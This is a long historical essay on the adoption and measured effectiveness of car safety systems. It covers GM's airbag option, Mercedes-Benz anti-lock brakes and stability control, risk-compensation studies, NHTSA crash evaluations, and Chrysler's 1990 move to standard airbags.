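Sales of an option understate demand for it, because they include only people who heard about it, found a dealer willing to order it, accepted whatever they had to give up, and thought it worth the price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one GM buyer in ten got a fair explanation of the airbag, and that half of those would consider a car without a tilting wheel. Sales of 0.46 percent would then mean that about 9 percent of the people with a real choice bought one. The surveys overstate demand, because people can say yes to an interviewer without having to buy anything. Demand at around $300 was between half a percent and 40 percent, which is too wide a range to guide a carmaker or a regulator.

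The sales show that few buyers wanted an airbag badly enough to insist on one. A carmaker in 1974 could not expect to recover its tooling costs by offering an unfamiliar $300 device as an option and leaving dealers to explain it. NHTSA said it was reasonable to assume that a better marketing strategy would have worked. The consultants had identified obstacles, but nobody had tested whether removing them would increase sales.

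The figures also do not show how buyers would have reacted to airbags as standard equipment, built in large numbers at a lower cost. Under GM's 1970 plan, every 1975 GM car would have had an airbag, so dealers could not have offered a car without one, and customers who disliked the idea would have had to go to another make. The number who left would have been a far better measure of what buyers thought of airbags.

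## Anti-lock brakes and stability control at Mercedes-Benz

In December 1978, two years after GM's airbag option ended, Mercedes-Benz began selling anti-lock brakes (ABS) on its large S-Class sedan. Like the airbag, ABS was optional, but it cost DM 2,217.60 (about $1,100), more than three times as much. Yet it eventually reached almost every new car. Mercedes's partner Bosch sold the system to other carmakers, so ABS could spread without Mercedes giving away any patents.

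Drivers wanted anti-lock brakes (ABS), which did very well on test tracks but had almost no effect on road deaths. Electronic stability control (ESC), which Mercedes introduced in 1995 using much of the same hardware, prevented far more fatal crashes.

### Why a locked wheel cannot steer

A car turns because its front tires roll at a slight angle to its path and the road pushes them sideways. A locked tire slides instead of rolling. Friction then acts against the direction of the slide, whichever way the wheel points, so the car keeps going straight. If the rear wheels lock first, nothing holds the back of the car in line and it can spin.

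Locking the wheels also weakens braking. In *Effectiveness of ABS and Vehicle Stability Control Systems*, a 2004 study for an Australian motoring club, Burton, Delaney and colleagues explain that grip rises with brake pressure up to a peak, then falls as the wheel begins to skid. The loss is small on dry asphalt and large on wet or icy roads.

ABS keeps each wheel near the peak by repeating a short cycle many times a second:

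1. A sensor measures how fast the wheel is turning.
2. An electronic controller looks for a sudden drop in that speed. Even in a very hard stop, a car loses only about 20 mph each second, so a wheel that loses 20 mph in a tenth of a second must be about to lock.
3. A valve releases some of the brake pressure on that wheel, which picks up speed again.
4. The pressure builds up until the wheel is once more about to lock.

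The driver feels the pedal pulse, and only has to keep pressing and steer.

*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) summarizes NHTSA's tests of 14 vehicles with four-wheel ABS between 1988 and 1991. With ABS on, no vehicle swung out of line in 494 straight-line emergency stops. With ABS off, vehicles swung out of line in about half of a similar number of stops. ABS typically shortened stopping distances by 14 percent on wet pavement and 5 percent on dry concrete. On gravel it lengthened them by 28 percent, because locked wheels push up a heap of stones that helps stop the car. The test drivers, however, were experts who knew what was coming and how to use the system.

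### What was first about the 1978 S-Class

Drivers could buy cars with anti-lock brakes years before Mercedes introduced its 1978 system, which the company calls a world first. *The anti-lock braking system and its development over many decades*, an article on the classic-car site Zwischengas, credits the British Jensen FF with an earlier system, a mechanical one derived from Dunlop's Maxaret aircraft brakes. Ford's Lincoln Continental Mark III and Chrysler's Imperial followed. The Imperial's system, which Bendix made and Chrysler called Sure Brake, already used electronics and worked on all four wheels.

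Bosch words its claim more carefully, calling the 1978 product "the first electronically-controlled digital four-wheel antilock braking system for passenger cars". The claim depends on the word "digital" because the Imperial had an electronic four-wheel system earlier.

Analog anti-lock controllers needed complicated circuits that failed fairly easily, and a controller that released the brakes at the wrong moment could cause a crash. The digital controllers that replaced them had fewer parts and could process the signals from all four wheels within milliseconds.

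### From a 1953 patent to standard equipment

Most of the project's history comes from Mercedes press texts reprinted by motoring sites. According to one of them, Autofreaks' *Happy 40th birthday ABS!*, Hans Scherenberg, the company's head of design, applied for a patent on an anti-lock device in 1953. Similar devices already worked on aircraft and trains, but making one for a car was harder because the sensors had to handle corners, rough roads and dirt.

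Mercedes began concrete development of anti-lock brakes in 1963 and partnered with Teldix, an electronics firm in Heidelberg, in 1966. Both companies had tried mechanical sensors without success. The Auto Channel's *ABS* (2009), another Mercedes text, reports that the partners solved the problem in 1967, when they developed sensors that used magnetic induction to measure wheel speed without touching the wheel.

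On December 12, 1970, Mercedes demonstrated its anti-lock braking system to the press at its test track in Untertürkheim. The cars stopped impressively, but the analog electronics were not reliable enough to sell. Bosch, which later took over Teldix, then spent five years producing the first digital control unit for testing. Mercedes presented the finished system in August 1978 and offered it on all its passenger cars two years later.

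Sources disagree about when ABS became standard. The 2009 Mercedes text gives 1984, Zwischengas gives 1986, and the later Mercedes text gives October 1992 for all passenger cars. Some Mercedes lines in the United States had standard ABS in 1985, according to Kahane and Dang, so the earlier dates probably refer to particular models or markets. October 1992 is the best date for the whole range. Auto-Medienportal's *Im Rückspiegel*, a German trade article, gives the same date, but in nearly the same words as Mercedes, so it adds little support.

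Mercedes took almost fourteen years to move anti-lock brakes from an option on one model to standard equipment on every car. Volvo had made its three-point belt standard almost at once, but a belt was cheap. By moving more slowly, Mercedes could charge the first buyers for an expensive new system while its cost fell.

### How Bosch spread the system

A patent that Scherenberg applied for in 1953 would have expired before the anti-lock system's 1978 launch. Bosch was free to sell the system to Mercedes' competitors, regardless of any newer patents protecting it. According to the NZ Herald, the BMW 7 Series, a direct rival of the S-Class, was the next car to get it.

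Volvo had tried to spread its safety technology to other carmakers through free licensing, but selling through a supplier solved that problem for ABS. A carmaker that bought ABS from Bosch got the engineering and the right to use it in one purchase, without repeating years of research. Bosch recovered its costs from many customers instead of one, and had a strong incentive to persuade carmakers to adopt the system.

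Teves, a competing supplier that is now part of Continental, developed its own microprocessor-controlled anti-lock system. Continental describes the Teves MK II as the first ABS to combine the brake booster, hydraulic control and anti-lock functions in one compact unit, and dates the simpler MK IV to 1989.

The Bosch system reached the United States in 1985, according to The Auto Channel's *Bosch Salutes Heritage and Innovation of Automotive Industry* (2008). That year ABS was standard on some BMW, Lincoln and Mercedes lines, and in 1986 it became standard on the Chevrolet Corvette. GM made it standard on most of its cars in 1991 and 1992. From 1994 onward, at least 55 percent of new American cars had ABS.

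The price of ABS fell as production grew. Government contractors took apart the brake systems of several cars and estimated how much ABS added to the purchase price. The average was $598 for five cars of the 1988 to 1990 model years, in 2002 dollars, and $382 for 11 makes and models from 2004 to 2006, in 2006 dollars. Prices in general rose about 12 percent between 2002 and 2006, so the average fell about 43 percent after inflation. Zwischengas reports that the systems also became lighter and mechanically simpler. By 2018, Bosch had made about 457 million ABS and ESC systems.

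Suppliers spread ABS to other carmakers, but about 40 percent of new American cars still lacked it in the 2005 model year, 27 years after it became an option on the S-Class. Most were small, cheap models. The share of cars with ABS fell between 1999 and 2003 because some carmakers made it optional again on models where it had been standard.

Burton and colleagues report that the European carmakers' trade association voluntarily committed to fitting ABS to all new vehicles, in discussions with the European Commission about protecting pedestrians.

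### The Munich taxi experiment

An early study of German crashes had predicted that putting ABS in every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. Researchers in Munich soon got a chance to test ABS in traffic and look for risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when one feels better protected. The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde had developed an extreme version of this idea, in which people keep adjusting their behavior until they return to the level of risk they accept. If Wilde was right, ABS would not reduce crashes in the long run.

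Aschenbrenner and Biehl describe the experiment in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. They randomly assigned drivers to otherwise identical taxis with and without ABS, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving behavior in 1985 and 1986. Careful drivers could not choose the cars with ABS, so the experiment avoided the selection effect that made Volvo's belt studies hard to interpret.

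Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research center, reviewed the results for taxis with and without ABS. Taxis with ABS had a slightly higher accident rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations that required quick action to avoid a collision. A further year of company records showed no difference between the two groups in the number or severity of accidents, but the ABS taxis had more accidents on slippery roads.

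Supporters and critics of ABS have both overstated this result. Pfafferott wrote in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* that drivers with ABS had "rather more" accidents, without mentioning that chance could explain the difference. Auto-Medienportal dismisses the study as a short trial with about 50 taxi drivers. The fleet was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the accident records covered three years, and randomized experiments of this kind are rare in road safety.

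In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans interpreted the experiment more favorably. He argued that ABS reduced harm overall because the crashes it seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented. Evans worked for GM, which was then selling millions of cars with ABS. The company records do not support his interpretation, because they showed no difference in severity.

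Other studies also found signs of risk compensation. Canadian test drivers drove faster through a curve if they had seen what ABS could do. In Oslo, taxis with ABS followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without it. At 50 mph, that difference is about 44 feet. Unlike the Munich researchers, the Oslo team observed drivers in their usual cars, so those with ABS may have been drivers who would have followed more closely even without it.

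### Insurance claims in the 1990s

Seven GM models had no ABS in 1991 and standard ABS in 1992. This gave American researchers an unusually good comparison, because buyers of these cars had not specifically chosen ABS. In January 1994 the Highway Loss Data Institute, which insurers fund, compared collision claims for the two model years and found little or no difference in how often owners claimed or how much the repairs cost.

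This was weaker evidence against ABS than it seemed, because most collision claims come from minor bumps at low speed, where ABS rarely makes a difference. A real benefit in serious crashes could be too small a share of the total to notice. A Canadian study found 9 percent fewer claims but a 10 percent higher average cost, so the total cost barely changed.

The insurers nevertheless used the findings to attack the carmakers' advertising. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Lock Brakes Slammed by Insurance Study*, a spokesman for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complained that carmakers had marketed ABS as an alternative to airbags. He thought buyers should spend the money, up to $500, on a larger car instead. GM called the data "cursory", and Ford replied that customers were choosing to pay for ABS.

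Ford was right that buyers wanted ABS. Burton and colleagues cite an American poll in which car buyers ranked it second only to seat belts. Unlike with GM's airbag, drivers could try ABS on a wet road and feel it working. They could learn how it affected braking and steering this way, but not how many crashes it prevented.

Auto-Medienportal claims that American dealers ordered only cars without ABS after the insurers' criticism, until a Teves advertising campaign ended the panic. This cannot be true of dealers generally, because more than half of new cars had ABS every year from 1994.

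### The effect on deaths

NHTSA's *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars* (Kahane, 1994) looked at crash types separately. Because NHTSA had no reliable count of how far cars with and without ABS had traveled, Kahane compared crashes that ABS might affect with crashes it should hardly affect, using cars from the last two model years without ABS and the first two with it.

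Kahane used fatal crashes with other vehicles on dry roads as the control group. Cars without ABS had 431 fatal crashes in which they rolled over or hit a fixed object and 1,021 control crashes, a ratio of 0.42. Cars with ABS had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54. The second ratio is 28 percent higher, so Kahane concluded that ABS was associated with an increase of that size in fatal run-off-road crashes. Fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads fell by 24 percent, and those with pedestrians, cyclists, trains or animals fell by 27 percent. Overall, the increases and reductions nearly canceled out.

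These findings ended the push for a mandate. In 1991 Congress had told NHTSA to consider new brake standards, including ABS. In July 1996 the agency indefinitely postponed any ABS requirement for cars and light trucks.

In 2009 Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis with data from 1995 to 2007. They also corrected for airbags, which many models had received at about the same time as ABS. The table gives their estimates for passenger cars. A minus sign means fewer crashes with ABS.

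| Type of crash | Fatal crashes, all roads | Fatal crashes, wet or icy roads | All crashes, all roads | All crashes, wet or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| Hitting a fixed object side-on | +30% | +85% | +20% | +43% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | No change | +8% | +8% |
| Hitting another vehicle, with the driver at fault | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |

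Kahane and Dang estimated that ABS reduced all fatal crashes by 1 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from a 4 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase, so ABS had at most a small effect on the total. They also found a statistically significant 6 percent reduction in all crashes, and a similar reduction in crashes with nonfatal injuries.

By one estimate, ABS prevented damage and minor injuries worth $6.0 billion to $7.6 billion for each year's new vehicles, at a cost of $6.5 billion. Drivers who paid for ABS therefore got something useful, but it mainly protected them from ordinary collisions.

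A 1996 study by the insurers' institute found that cars with ABS were involved in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians or people in other vehicles, but in more crashes that killed their own occupants. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid puts the increase for occupants at 24 percent. If these early results were right, ABS protected other people in fatal crashes but made the buyer less safe.

German data also suggest that ABS and ESC benefit people other than the car's owner. *Positive Externalities from Active Car Safety Systems* found that the two systems reduced the damage in crashes that other drivers caused, and concluded that an unregulated market would probably provide too little of both.

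### Why more cars ran off the road

Risk compensation is one possible explanation. Evans found that GM cars with ABS were 32 percent less likely to hit the car ahead on wet roads. An earlier paper from the same research estimated that they were 23 percent more likely to do so on dry roads, as might happen if their drivers followed too closely. But the margin of error on that estimate was 15 percentage points. If this was one standard error, as in Evans's later paper, the increase could easily be due to chance.

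NHTSA's research found little evidence that ABS made drivers more aggressive. The agency measured the speeds of passing cars and reported no significant difference between those with ABS and those without, though average speeds were slightly higher with ABS at every site. A simulator study and a long-term study of volunteers on the road gave similar results. Risk compensation also does not easily explain the pattern of crashes. If people with ABS simply drove faster and followed more closely, they should have hit other cars more often, but such collisions fell sharply.

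Misuse explains more of the early increase. Many drivers had learned to pump the brakes on slippery roads, which stops ABS from working properly. Others released the pedal when it began to shake. From 1995, NHTSA, carmakers, suppliers and insurers ran a campaign telling drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes then fell from 28 percent in the early studies to 9 percent in the long-term study. The airbag correction cannot explain this fall, because leaving it out made ABS look better than it was.

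A 2002 study by Harless and Hoffer, reviewed by Kahane and Dang, found that the early increase was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with ABS had 64 percent more fatal crashes than expected, while sober ones had 11 percent fewer. The increase disappeared in the next three years. Harless and Hoffer thought that drinking drivers were especially bad at using ABS at first but later learned. Risk compensation could also differ between people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, an Israeli study, linked safety equipment to more speeding tickets, but only among drivers who also had parking tickets.

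Misuse does not easily explain the remaining 9 percent increase. The increase was about the same for older and newer cars, including those with the latest ABS, and by then drivers had had years to learn to use it.

A third explanation is that ABS let people steer off the road. A panicked driver may steer sharply while braking. If the wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead, perhaps into the car in front, but with ABS it turns and may leave the road or start to spin. On a wet road, hard braking uses up most of the tires' grip, so even moderate steering can make them slide. This fits the large increase in cars hitting trees and poles side-on, because a car usually has to be turning or sliding sideways to hit something that way. It also explains how the same system could reduce collisions with other vehicles.

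Kahane and Dang considered this idea but found little direct evidence for it. NHTSA's volunteers and simulator drivers rarely steered off the road. Even so, the idea fits the crash data better than the other explanations. Misuse probably caused much of the early increase. Risk compensation seems to have occurred among some taxi drivers, but to have been too small to explain the American results.

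### Stability control and the A-Class

ESC counteracts skids that drivers with only ABS must correct themselves. It compares the direction the driver is steering with the car's actual movement, using sensors for steering angle, sideways acceleration and yaw rate (how fast the car is rotating). If the back of the car starts to swing out, ESC brakes the outer front wheel, which pulls the car back into line. If the car runs wide, ESC brakes the inner rear wheel. It can also reduce engine power.

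Electronic stability control (ESC) needs the wheel-speed sensors and valves of anti-lock brakes (ABS), so a carmaker that already fitted ABS could add ESC without building a second brake system. The main difference is that ABS works only while the driver is braking, whereas ESC can act before the driver notices the skid.

Mercedes launched ESC, under the name ESP, on its S-Class Coupé in 1995, according to AutoConnectedCar's *MB History of Safety Since 1978*. Bosch was again its partner. An expensive coupé was a natural place to start, for the same reasons the S-Class had been in 1978, and ESC might have taken just as long to reach cheaper cars.

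In October 1997, just after Mercedes put the A-Class small family car on sale, one rolled over when journalists from the Swedish magazine *Teknikens Värld* swerved it as if to avoid an elk. Mercedes at first disputed the test, then stopped deliveries for about three months, changed the suspension and tires, and made ESC standard on every A-Class. Because it made these changes together, the episode does not show how much ESC contributed to fixing the problem.

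Unlike Ford and Volvo, Mercedes fitted this equipment to protect sales it already expected. A small car that rolled over could also damage the reputation that supported its expensive models. The publicity also helped ESC. The president of the Deutscher Verkehrssicherheitsrat, Germany's road safety council, later credited the elk test with making ESC widely known.

Mercedes made ESC standard on all its cars by 1999, four years after introducing it. The company's own account does not mention the A-Class, but that car's rollover explains the speed more convincingly than a general commitment to safety, given how slowly ABS had become standard.

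ESC had much better crash results than ABS. NHTSA's 2007 evaluation compared cars that had both systems with earlier versions of the same models that had only ABS. ESC reduced all fatal crashes by 14 percent in cars and 28 percent in light trucks and vans, and fatal run-off-road crashes by 36 percent and 70 percent, respectively. These were early estimates, based on the models that had ESC by 2004. If they are right, a car with both systems has about 30 percent fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than a car with neither, even though ABS alone increases them by 9 percent.

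Risk compensation may also be weaker with ESC. Pfafferott reports that drivers are most likely to change their behavior when they can feel a safety feature working and it makes them feel safer. ABS shakes the brake pedal whenever it operates, but most drivers seldom notice ESC.

In 2005, Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule on electronic stability control (ESC), and the agency issued it in April 2007. In the 2007 model year, 22 percent of new cars and 53 percent of new light trucks and vans already had ESC. The requirement phased in from September 2008 and covered all new light vehicles from September 2011. Since every ESC system includes ABS, the rule also put ABS in every new car, fifteen years after NHTSA had shelved a separate ABS requirement. The European Union required ESC on new types of car from November 2011 and on all new cars from November 2014.

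## Airbags at Mercedes-Benz and Chrysler

Mercedes-Benz developed an airbag during the same years as its anti-lock brakes and delivered its first cars with one in December 1980. GM had sold about 10,000 cars with airbags before dropping the option four years earlier, although Mercedes company texts present the Mercedes airbag as the first in a production car. Mercedes was first only in combining the airbag with a three-point belt and a device that tightened the passenger's belt.

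Chrysler made driver's airbags standard on all its American-built cars for the 1990 model year. By then US law required some kind of passive restraint, and Chrysler chose a more expensive kind than it had to.

### A bag that supplements the belt

Mercedes kept the shoulder belt and added an airbag, whereas GM had designed its airbag to replace the belt. Clark's *Mercedes-Benz Safety* (2011) quotes a 1970 letter in which the company told a German motoring magazine that an airbag worked well with a lap belt. The title of a November 1980 technical article, *Neue Rückhaltesysteme als Ergänzung des Dreipunkt-Automatikgurtes*, described the finished system as a supplement to the three-point belt. Mercedes later sold it in the United States as the Supplemental Restraint System (SRS), a name that other carmakers borrowed.

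The driver got an airbag, a three-point belt and a steel-tube knee bolster. The front passenger got a belt with a tensioner but no airbag. In a frontal crash at least as severe as hitting a barrier at 12 mph, one electronic sensor triggered both the airbag and the tensioner. A small propellant charge pulled the passenger's belt tight within milliseconds. This removed the slack left by the retractor and loose clothing, so the belt began to slow the passenger sooner.

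### From research to standard equipment

Mercedes started work on airbags in 1966 and began testing ways to generate the gas in 1967. According to Clark, American plans to require automatic protection further spurred the research. LACar's *40 Years Ago* (2020), which reprints much of a company release, reports about 250 crash tests, more than 2,500 sled tests and thousands of tests of individual components. The company is the only available source for these numbers. Bosch was again the development partner.

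A US government demonstration programme also nearly put Mercedes airbags on the road earlier. In January 1977 the company agreed to build 900 cars with driver's airbags for the programme, alongside 300,000 airbag cars from GM and 140,000 from Ford. The expected price of a driver's airbag was only $50. The manufacturers abandoned the programme that June, when a new Secretary of Transportation ordered passive restraints in all cars instead.

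Clark writes that the airbag went on sale in July 1981, but *The Daimler-Benz Supplemental Restraint System* (Reidelbach, 1985), an engineering paper written much closer to the event, gives December 1980. Both dates can be right. LACar describes a limited number of deliveries in December and just over 100 cars in January and February, so ordinary orders probably began in July.

The airbag and tensioner together cost DM 1,525.50 (about $675), or 2.5 percent of the price of a 500 SEL, the most expensive S-Class sedan. In the first year 2,636 customers bought them. By around the end of 1983, the company had sold about 25,000 of these cars in Europe. It told the American regulator, NHTSA, that 17 percent of S-Class cars sold in Germany and 9.6 percent of those sold worldwide had the option.

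GM had managed 0.46 percent. Mercedes buyers were richer, kept their shoulder belts and bought from a company with a reputation for safety. Any of these, or better selling by dealers, could explain the difference. The German sales show that some customers would buy an airbag as an option, which many people in Detroit had doubted since 1976.

Mercedes brought the system to the United States for the 1984 model year at $880 and expected to sell about 5,000 that year. For 1986 it planned to offer the airbag on a tenth of its American cars, if orders justified it. Instead, according to Invention & Technology, the airbag became standard across the American line that year. The driver's airbag did not become standard across the company's worldwide range until 1992. Mercedes probably made it standard in America sooner because a new US rule was about to require passive restraints, and the company already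 had one it could fit to every car.

### What Daimler-Benz patented

Daimler-Benz, which made Mercedes cars, applied for a German airbag patent on October 23, 1971. Clark calls it the key document for the company's later airbag work. The patent could not have covered the basic idea of an airbag, because other inventors had already published that idea. Deutsches Patent- und Markenamt's *Airbag* (2021) describes the patent of Walter Linderer, a Munich engineer who applied in 1951. In his design, a hard knock on the bumper closed an electrical contact, which opened a valve and let compressed air into the bag.

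The American version of the Daimler-Benz patent, *Protective device, especially for the passengers of motor vehicles* (Patzelt, Schiesterl and Seybold, 1975), is about how the bag unfolds. It reports that in tests the gas drove the bag straight at the driver before it spread sideways, so the bag could hit the driver in the face. If the driver had already moved close to the wheel, the bag had no room to spread and slid upward, protecting the head but not the chest.

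The company had already tried placing an insert across the stream of gas to push it sideways, but this did not work well enough. In the new patent, the inventors glued or sewed the insert to the front of the bag and tied it to the steering wheel with cords. The cords limited how far the bag could shoot forward, so it opened as a disk in front of the wheel. They also reduced the load on the bag's mounting, where forces had reached the equivalent of 880 pounds.

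The main American claim covers this arrangement of insert and cords. It describes the airbag, the gas supply and the insert as already existing. A rival could therefore sell an airbag without infringing the claim, as long as the airbag controlled the gas in another way. The German claims may have been somewhat broader.

It is not known whether Daimler-Benz licensed or enforced the patent. Neither Clark nor the company's own *Protective airbags* mentions a fee, a free licence or a lawsuit. Under the seventeen-year rule, the American patent would have expired in April 1992, when several competitors were already selling airbags in the United States. They may have used different designs or paid for a licence, or Daimler-Benz may have chosen not to enforce the patent. There is no evidence that it gave its invention to the world, as Volvo is sometimes said to have done with its belt.

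As with anti-lock brakes, rivals could buy much of what they needed from suppliers. By 1984 the German firm Bayern-Chemie, which made the gas generator for Mercedes, was supplying the same part for an American kit that added airbags to existing cars. Invention & Technology credits two American firms with much of the later growth. Allen Breed, an engineer in New Jersey, developed a crash sensor in 1969 that cost about five dollars. A magnet held back a steel ball, which slid forward in a crash and closed an electrical contact. Morton, a chemical company, became the largest maker of the propellant.

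### The 1984 rule

The 1977 American order requiring passive restraints never took effect. NHTSA withdrew it in October 1981 because carmakers were planning to comply with automatic belts that people could detach. In June 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not justified the withdrawal, and pointed out that it could have considered requiring airbags or belts that did not detach.

Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, announced a rule on July 11, 1984, that required carmakers to phase in passive restraints. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) required them in 10 percent of cars built from September 1986, 25 percent from September 1987, 40 percent from September 1988, and all cars from September 1989. The government would drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable seat belt laws by April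 1989. Dole (1984), in *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole*, also announced a $40 million-a-year campaign to promote seat belts and belt laws, with private companies paying half.

Carmakers could choose how to comply. Most automatic belts were attached to the door and wrapped around the occupant when the door closed, while others ran along a motorized track. In its 1984 analysis, NHTSA compared automatic belts with a driver's airbag, assuming high-volume production and 1982 prices.

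| | Automatic belts, both front seats | Driver's airbag |
|---|---|---|
| Added price of the car | $40 | $220 |
| Extra fuel over the car's life | $11 | $12 |
| Insurance savings over the car's life | $7–22 if 20% of people use them, $100–144 if 70% do | $44–104 |
| Deaths prevented each year, once all cars have them | 520–980 at 20% use, 5,030–7,510 at 70% use | 3,200–6,520 |

Automatic belts cost much less than airbags, but they could save as many lives only if most people left them fastened. The airbag's benefit depended far less on what people did. But insurance savings would never cover its cost, so a carmaker that chose airbags had to believe that buyers would pay for the protection or dislike the belts.

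Until September 1989, the rule helped airbags by counting a car that protected its driver without automatic belts as one and a half cars. This narrowed the cost gap, but belts were still cheaper. At NHTSA's prices, a firm building 100,000 cars in the first year could comply by fitting automatic belts to 10,000 cars for a total of $400,000, or airbags to about 6,700 cars for nearly $1.5 million.

### Chrysler's choice

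Lee Iacocca, whose credit offer had helped Ford through 1956, was an unlikely champion of airbags. In the early 1970s, as a senior Ford executive, he went to the White House with Henry Ford II to ask President Nixon for relief from the passive-restraint rules. Later, as chairman of Chrysler, he opposed airbags for most of the 1980s.

Chrysler changed course in 1988, and by July it had begun fitting driver's airbags as standard equipment on six car lines, including the Dodge Daytona and the LeBaron coupe and convertible (Automotive Fleet, 1988). In June 1989 it announced that all its American-built cars would have them for the 1990 model year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. Briefing* (1989), this meant about a million vehicles, from the Chrysler Imperial to the cheap Dodge Omni and Plymouth Horizon. Small cars were harder to equip because they crumple over a shorter distance, leaving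 less time to inflate the bag. NHTSA had estimated in 1984 that carmakers might need up to five years to solve this.

The early airbags also helped Chrysler meet its quota. It expected to build about 200,000 airbag cars in the 1989 model year, which counted as 300,000 because airbags earned extra credit. If it built around a million cars that year, it needed 400,000, so the airbag cars covered three-quarters of the requirement. The decision for 1990 was more clearly voluntary. Every car then needed a passive restraint, but automatic belts would have satisfied the law, and airbags no longer earned extra credit. In the early 1990s, Chrysler also put driver's airbags in its minivans, which the 1984 rule did not cover.

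Chrysler's cost per car is unknown. By NHTSA's estimates, a driver's airbag cost $180 more than automatic belts, or about $230 more in 1989 money. At a million cars a year, that is $230 million. The real figure may have been higher, since GM's president, Robert Stempel, said in 1989 that airbags still cost more than $500. But these are prices to the buyer, including the dealer's share, so Chrysler would have paid less.

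Iacocca promoted the airbags himself in television commercials and full-page newspaper advertisements, which accused the industry of acting too slowly on safety. In 1990 he called airbags "the most important safety advancement since four-wheel brakes".

On March 12, 1990, two 1989 Chrysler LeBarons collided on a blind hilltop near Culpeper, Virginia, in the first recorded crash between two cars in which airbags protected both drivers. Priscilla Vansteelant drifted across the center line and hit Ronald Woody's car corner to corner at a combined speed of 70 mph. Only Vansteelant was wearing a seat belt, but both drivers walked away with minor injuries. They appeared together in a safety film, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety put the wrecks on display.

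If both cars were traveling at about 35 mph, the crash was roughly as severe as the 30 mph barrier impact that engineers designed airbags for. The crash was persuasive publicity, and it showed that the bags worked as intended on the road. But some unbelted drivers survive such crashes without an airbag, so no one could tell from Woody's escape how many lives airbags would save.

### Chrysler's sales and its rivals

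Invention & Technology writes that the public "changed its mind overnight" about airbags, but gives no sales figures for Chrysler. National sales would be hard to interpret because a recession began in July 1990. A better test would compare sales of the six Chrysler lines that got airbags in 1988 with sales of its other cars, before and after that year. None of the accounts makes this comparison, so the claim that airbags increased Chrysler's sales remains unproven.

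Other carmakers were also adding airbags. The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Bag Numbers Balloon As Rules Tighten* reported that the industry expected to sell 2.9 million cars with airbags in the United States in the 1990 model year, up from 700,000 in 1989 and 400,000 in 1988. Ford planned to put airbags in about a million cars, half its total, and GM planned to put them in 500,000, about one in six.

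Invention & Technology says that Chrysler's decision caught Ford and GM unprepared. This fits GM better than Ford. In a letter to a car buyer, NHTSA listed Ford's plan for a million airbag cars alongside a Chrysler plan for 700,000 to 900,000. The lower Chrysler figure suggests that the letter predates the June 1989 announcement. If so, Ford had already committed to airbags on a large scale, and the 1990 deadline explains the timing for both companies.

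Chrysler's example probably did more than Mercedes-Benz's to spread airbags. Automatic belts were awkward, and buyers could now get an ordinary belt and an airbag in a cheap American car. Carmakers began replacing automatic belts with airbags even though the law allowed both. The change also reached Japan, where the American rule did not apply. In March 1990, Toyota announced that it would introduce airbags across its Japanese range over the next two years (Toyota, 1990). In 1991 the US Congress ordered airbags for both front seats of all new cars and light trucks, so carmakers could no longer choose automatic belts instead.

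### How many lives airbags save

NHTSA and GM both estimated that belts provide most of the protection. The table gives the reduction in a driver's risk of death compared with using no restraint. NHTSA's ranges also apply to front-seat passengers.

| Protection | NHTSA, 1984 | General Motors, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag alone | 20–40% | 18% |
| Lap and shoulder belt alone | 40–50% | 42% |
| Airbag with lap and shoulder belt | 45–55% | 47% |

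By GM's figures, wearing a belt cuts a driver's risk of death to 58 percent of its original level, and adding an airbag lowers it to 53 percent. The airbag therefore prevents about one in twelve of the deaths that would still happen among belted drivers. These results support Mercedes's view of the airbag as a supplement to the belt. NHTSA's *Consumer Information* (1987) likewise told buyers always to wear a belt with an airbag.

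Later crash data showed a similar effect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found about 24 percent fewer driver deaths in frontal crashes in cars with airbags and belts than in cars with belts only. Frontal crashes cause roughly 40 to 55 percent of deaths, depending on the definition of a frontal crash. If airbags make no difference in other crashes, they reduce all driver deaths by about 10 to 13 percent. These figures include drivers who did not buckle up, whom airbags help more.

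Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* reports the government's total as of July 2004. Auto-Medienportal gives NHTSA's figure for 1990 to 2007 as 24,334 lives saved. Together, the totals imply that airbags saved roughly 2,700 lives a year in the mid-2000s. Nobody can identify the people saved, so these numbers depend on estimates of effectiveness like those above.

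In 1984 NHTSA predicted that airbags in both front seats would save 4,570 to 9,110 lives a year. It assumed that only 12.5 percent of people would wear belts, but by 2004 about 79 percent did, so belts were already saving many of the people whom airbags might have saved. Some older cars still had no airbags.

State belt laws explain the rise in seat belt use, from 11 percent of drivers in 1982 to 66 percent in 1993, much better than airbags do. Invention & Technology suggests that airbags encouraged people to buckle up, but carmakers had sold only about four million airbag cars by the end of the 1990 model year, in a country with well over 100 million cars.

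### Children and small adults

Between 1990 and 2007, NHTSA recorded 284 deaths caused by airbags (180 children and 104 adults), according to Auto-Medienportal. Airbags saved about 86 people for each person they killed.

Nearly all the children must have been in front of passenger airbags, which neither Chrysler's first airbag cars nor the original Mercedes system had. A passenger bag has to cross a larger gap than a driver's bag, so it is bigger. The first Mercedes version, an option from 1988, held almost 170 liters, compared with 60 to 70 liters for the driver's bag. A passenger bag could strike a child who was leaning forward or had slid off the seat. A rear-facing infant seat was especially dangerous because it put the baby's head right next to the bag.

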